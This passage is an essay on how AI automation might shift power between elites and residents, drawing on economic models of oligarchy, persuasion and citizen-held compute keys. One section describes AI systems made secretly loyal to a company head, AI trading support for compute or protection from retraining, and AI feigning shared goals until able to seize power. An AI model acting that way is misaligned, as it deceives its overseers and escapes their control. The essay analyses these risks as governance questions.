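Unlike Carvalho's factory owners, who can stop selling to the public, the owners in Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) must keep selling to it. Consumers in his model buy one unit of each good, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. A different owner, or "oligarch", controls the modern technology for making each good, and the oligarchs together control the government. When AI replaces all skilled workers, everyone earns the same unskilled wage. Producers of necessities benefit because they save on staff and still sell to everyone, but producers of luxuries lose their customers.

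Luxury producers therefore want a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) funded by a tax on profits, while producers of necessities want no tax. Suppose each good sells for 1 unit and costs half a unit to make, and a worker earns 10 units. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Saint-Paul's formulas.

| Tax on profits | Goods each worker can afford | After-tax profit per good sold | Owners' total profit per worker |
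|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 33% | 12 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 0.25 | 3.3 |

The producer of the twelfth good sells nothing to workers without a tax, so he would choose a tax rate of 33%. The producer of the fifth good would lose a third of his profit at that rate. If a luxury producer sets the policy, residents receive a basic income. If the oligarchs instead compete by offering rewards to a policymaker, the policy with the highest total profit wins, and that policy has no redistribution. Rivalry among the oligarchs hurts residents in this case because residents have nothing to offer the policymaker.

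The oligarchs could also restrict AI to keep skilled workers employed. According to Saint-Paul, a luxury producer in power would do this only if the government could not collect enough tax to fund the basic income the producer wanted. Competing lobbyists would do it only if they expected high taxes once AI was in use.

Workers in this model still earn a wage because making each good takes some unskilled labor. Under full automation they would earn nothing, so they could buy from owners only with money the owners had first given them through a tax. One owner might still profit if the others paid most of the tax. But we can infer that the owners as a group would have no commercial reason to keep residents as customers.

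### When generosity is cheap

Elites might share their wealth simply because they would lose very little by doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. They calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could increase global energy use a hundredfold.

Giving each of ten million residents $20,000 a year would cost a ruler $200 billion. That is half of a revenue of $400 billion, but it would be only 0.5% if revenue grew a hundredfold, and she would then need very little goodwill to pay it. Carvalho's suggestion that elites might see no reason for the masses to exist would also become less plausible, because elites would gain so little by getting rid of them.

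In selectorate theory, a ruler has no incentive to be generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries with fewer ethical restrictions might grow faster than others, so a ruler facing close competition might resent spending even 0.5%. Von Knebel suggests that elites might provide basic services to consolidate their power, as the Gulf monarchies do, but they would lose that motive if revolt were hopeless.

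### AI systems that refuse orders

A ruler needs to keep human soldiers content partly because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI system that could refuse might seem to be a supporter in the same sense. The answers below are inferred from selectorate theory's definitions.

A leader has to reward his supporters because they can back a rival instead. An AI system that strictly follows the law is different because no reward would persuade it to carry out an illegal order, and it would not help a rival break the law either. It would work more like an enforceable constitution, and the people who mattered would be those who could change the law or retrain the system.

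Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. A ruler would then need more controllers to cooperate, so W would be larger. But a small ambiguity in training could undo this. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots learn to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so in some circumstances they would follow the head of state's illegal orders.

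An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company might have AI systems make their successors secretly loyal to him, and some of those successors could end up in the army. A ruler might keep all 200 of her known supporters happy and still fall to one person she had never thought to reward. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company could use the same method to shut down its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power. Audits that exposed secret loyalties would also remove this protection.

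An AI system with goals of its own would be closest to a real supporter, because it could work for whichever faction offered what it wanted, such as more computing power or a guarantee against retraining. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such a system might pretend to share human goals until it was strong enough to take power for itself.

AI systems would also be hard to count as supporters. Ten thousand copies of one model would probably refuse orders together, so they would resemble one very powerful supporter more than ten thousand weak ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if each copy had a vote, most of the power would go to whichever AI systems copied themselves fastest. A ruler could not easily turn the copies against each other, but she could replace them all if she had kept an older, more obedient version.

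Residents would benefit only if the AI system's demands included something for them. If it insisted that election results be respected, it would resemble the radical Liberals of 1867, who already had power and used it to win other people the right to vote. If it demanded only more data centers, residents would still have no say, and less money would be left for public goods.

### Buying support or manufacturing it

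If residents' votes still counted, a faction could try to change what they wanted instead of giving it to them. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that needs support from at least half the public to carry out a policy. The elite can pay to shift opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. It also knows that it may want the opposite policy later.

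In this model, a single elite often pushes public opinion toward an even split and never away from one. When the public is evenly divided, a slight push is enough to create a majority for whatever the elite wants next. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite moves opinion toward an even split faster.

Two opposed elites that take turns in power have to be more careful about leaving the public divided, because a rival can easily win over a divided public too. The elite in power may therefore try to build a majority that is too expensive to overturn. Suppose each elite values its preferred policy at 1 unit, and shifting a share x of the public costs 25x² units. A rival could overturn a 60% majority by shifting 10 percentage points at a cost of 0.25, but overturning a 70% majority would take a 20-point shift and cost 1, which is as much as the policy is worth.

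An elite that starts with 60% support can secure a majority, meaning one its rival would not find worthwhile to overturn, at a cost of 0.25. That majority is worth 0.45 to the elite if it has an even chance of wanting the same policy in the next period and the discount factor is 0.9. But if the cost of persuasion fell below 4x², no majority would be secure, because a rival would find it worthwhile to overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations, both elites move back toward an even split when the cost of persuasion is very low.

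The elites in Kunievsky's model need public support but do not necessarily give the public anything in return. The cost function covers payments to voters as well as propaganda and schooling, so the model cannot show which method an elite would prefer.

The choice would presumably depend on price. Suppose an AI campaign costs $5 for each resident it targets and wins over one in twenty of them. Each extra vote then costs $100, so a resident who asked for $200 would get nothing. By inference, cheap persuasion limits what residents can charge for their votes, just as the option of hiring other controllers does. If two factions' campaigns cancelled each other out, the factions might have to compete with real concessions again, though a faction with much better AI than its rival could avoid this.

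Hadshar's scenario for the United States combines both methods. Elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to promise the best handouts, and the most generous one wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

Factions in this scenario compete for residents' votes by offering only handouts, which may make residents rich. No candidate offers them control over the AI systems, because the companies that own those systems influence who gets to run.

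### A key for every citizen

Residents would be harder to ignore if they owned something the factions needed. One proposal would give each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. The reasoning is that a government can stop sharing money whenever it likes, but citizens could withhold computing power as workers withhold labor. Chips could enforce citizens' control by shutting down unless they regularly received a valid digital signature.

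The keys would have to cover enough computing power to affect who wins. Suppose, for simplicity, that the faction with the most computing power rules. If two factions hold 40% and 30% and residents hold the remaining 30%, residents can put either faction in power, but if the factions hold 55% and 40%, the residents' 5% can't change the outcome. Residents could also keep their keys and still lose their influence. If total computing power doubled every year and the new chips had no keys, a 30% share would fall below 4% after three years.

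Each of ten million residents would control so little that no faction would miss it. They could influence who ruled only by acting together, like workers in a union. A resident whose only income is his lease might not be able to hold out for long, while a faction with its own chips could wait.

The factions would also look for cheaper ways to get the computing power. They might bribe the engineers who ran the signature system, or use AI campaigns to persuade residents to lease their shares for very little. A system that no small group could override would prevent the bribery but not the persuasion.

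The proposal handles broken promises better than voting does. If a faction leased computing power from residents one day at a time, they could cut it off as soon as it stopped paying, while voters would have to wait until the next election.

This works only if the ruler cannot take the keys by force. In her conversation with Qureshi, Hadshar described labor as something valuable that nobody can seize, even by locking people up. A key is less secure, because automated police could force a resident to activate his share. People often work badly under threat, but a chip would run just as well.

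AI controllers who already held all the computing power would have little reason to give away 30% of it. Residents would have a better chance of getting the keys before full automation, while rulers still needed workers, soldiers and voters. Once the keys existed, the weaker faction might defend them, as it might defend a vote that already counted.
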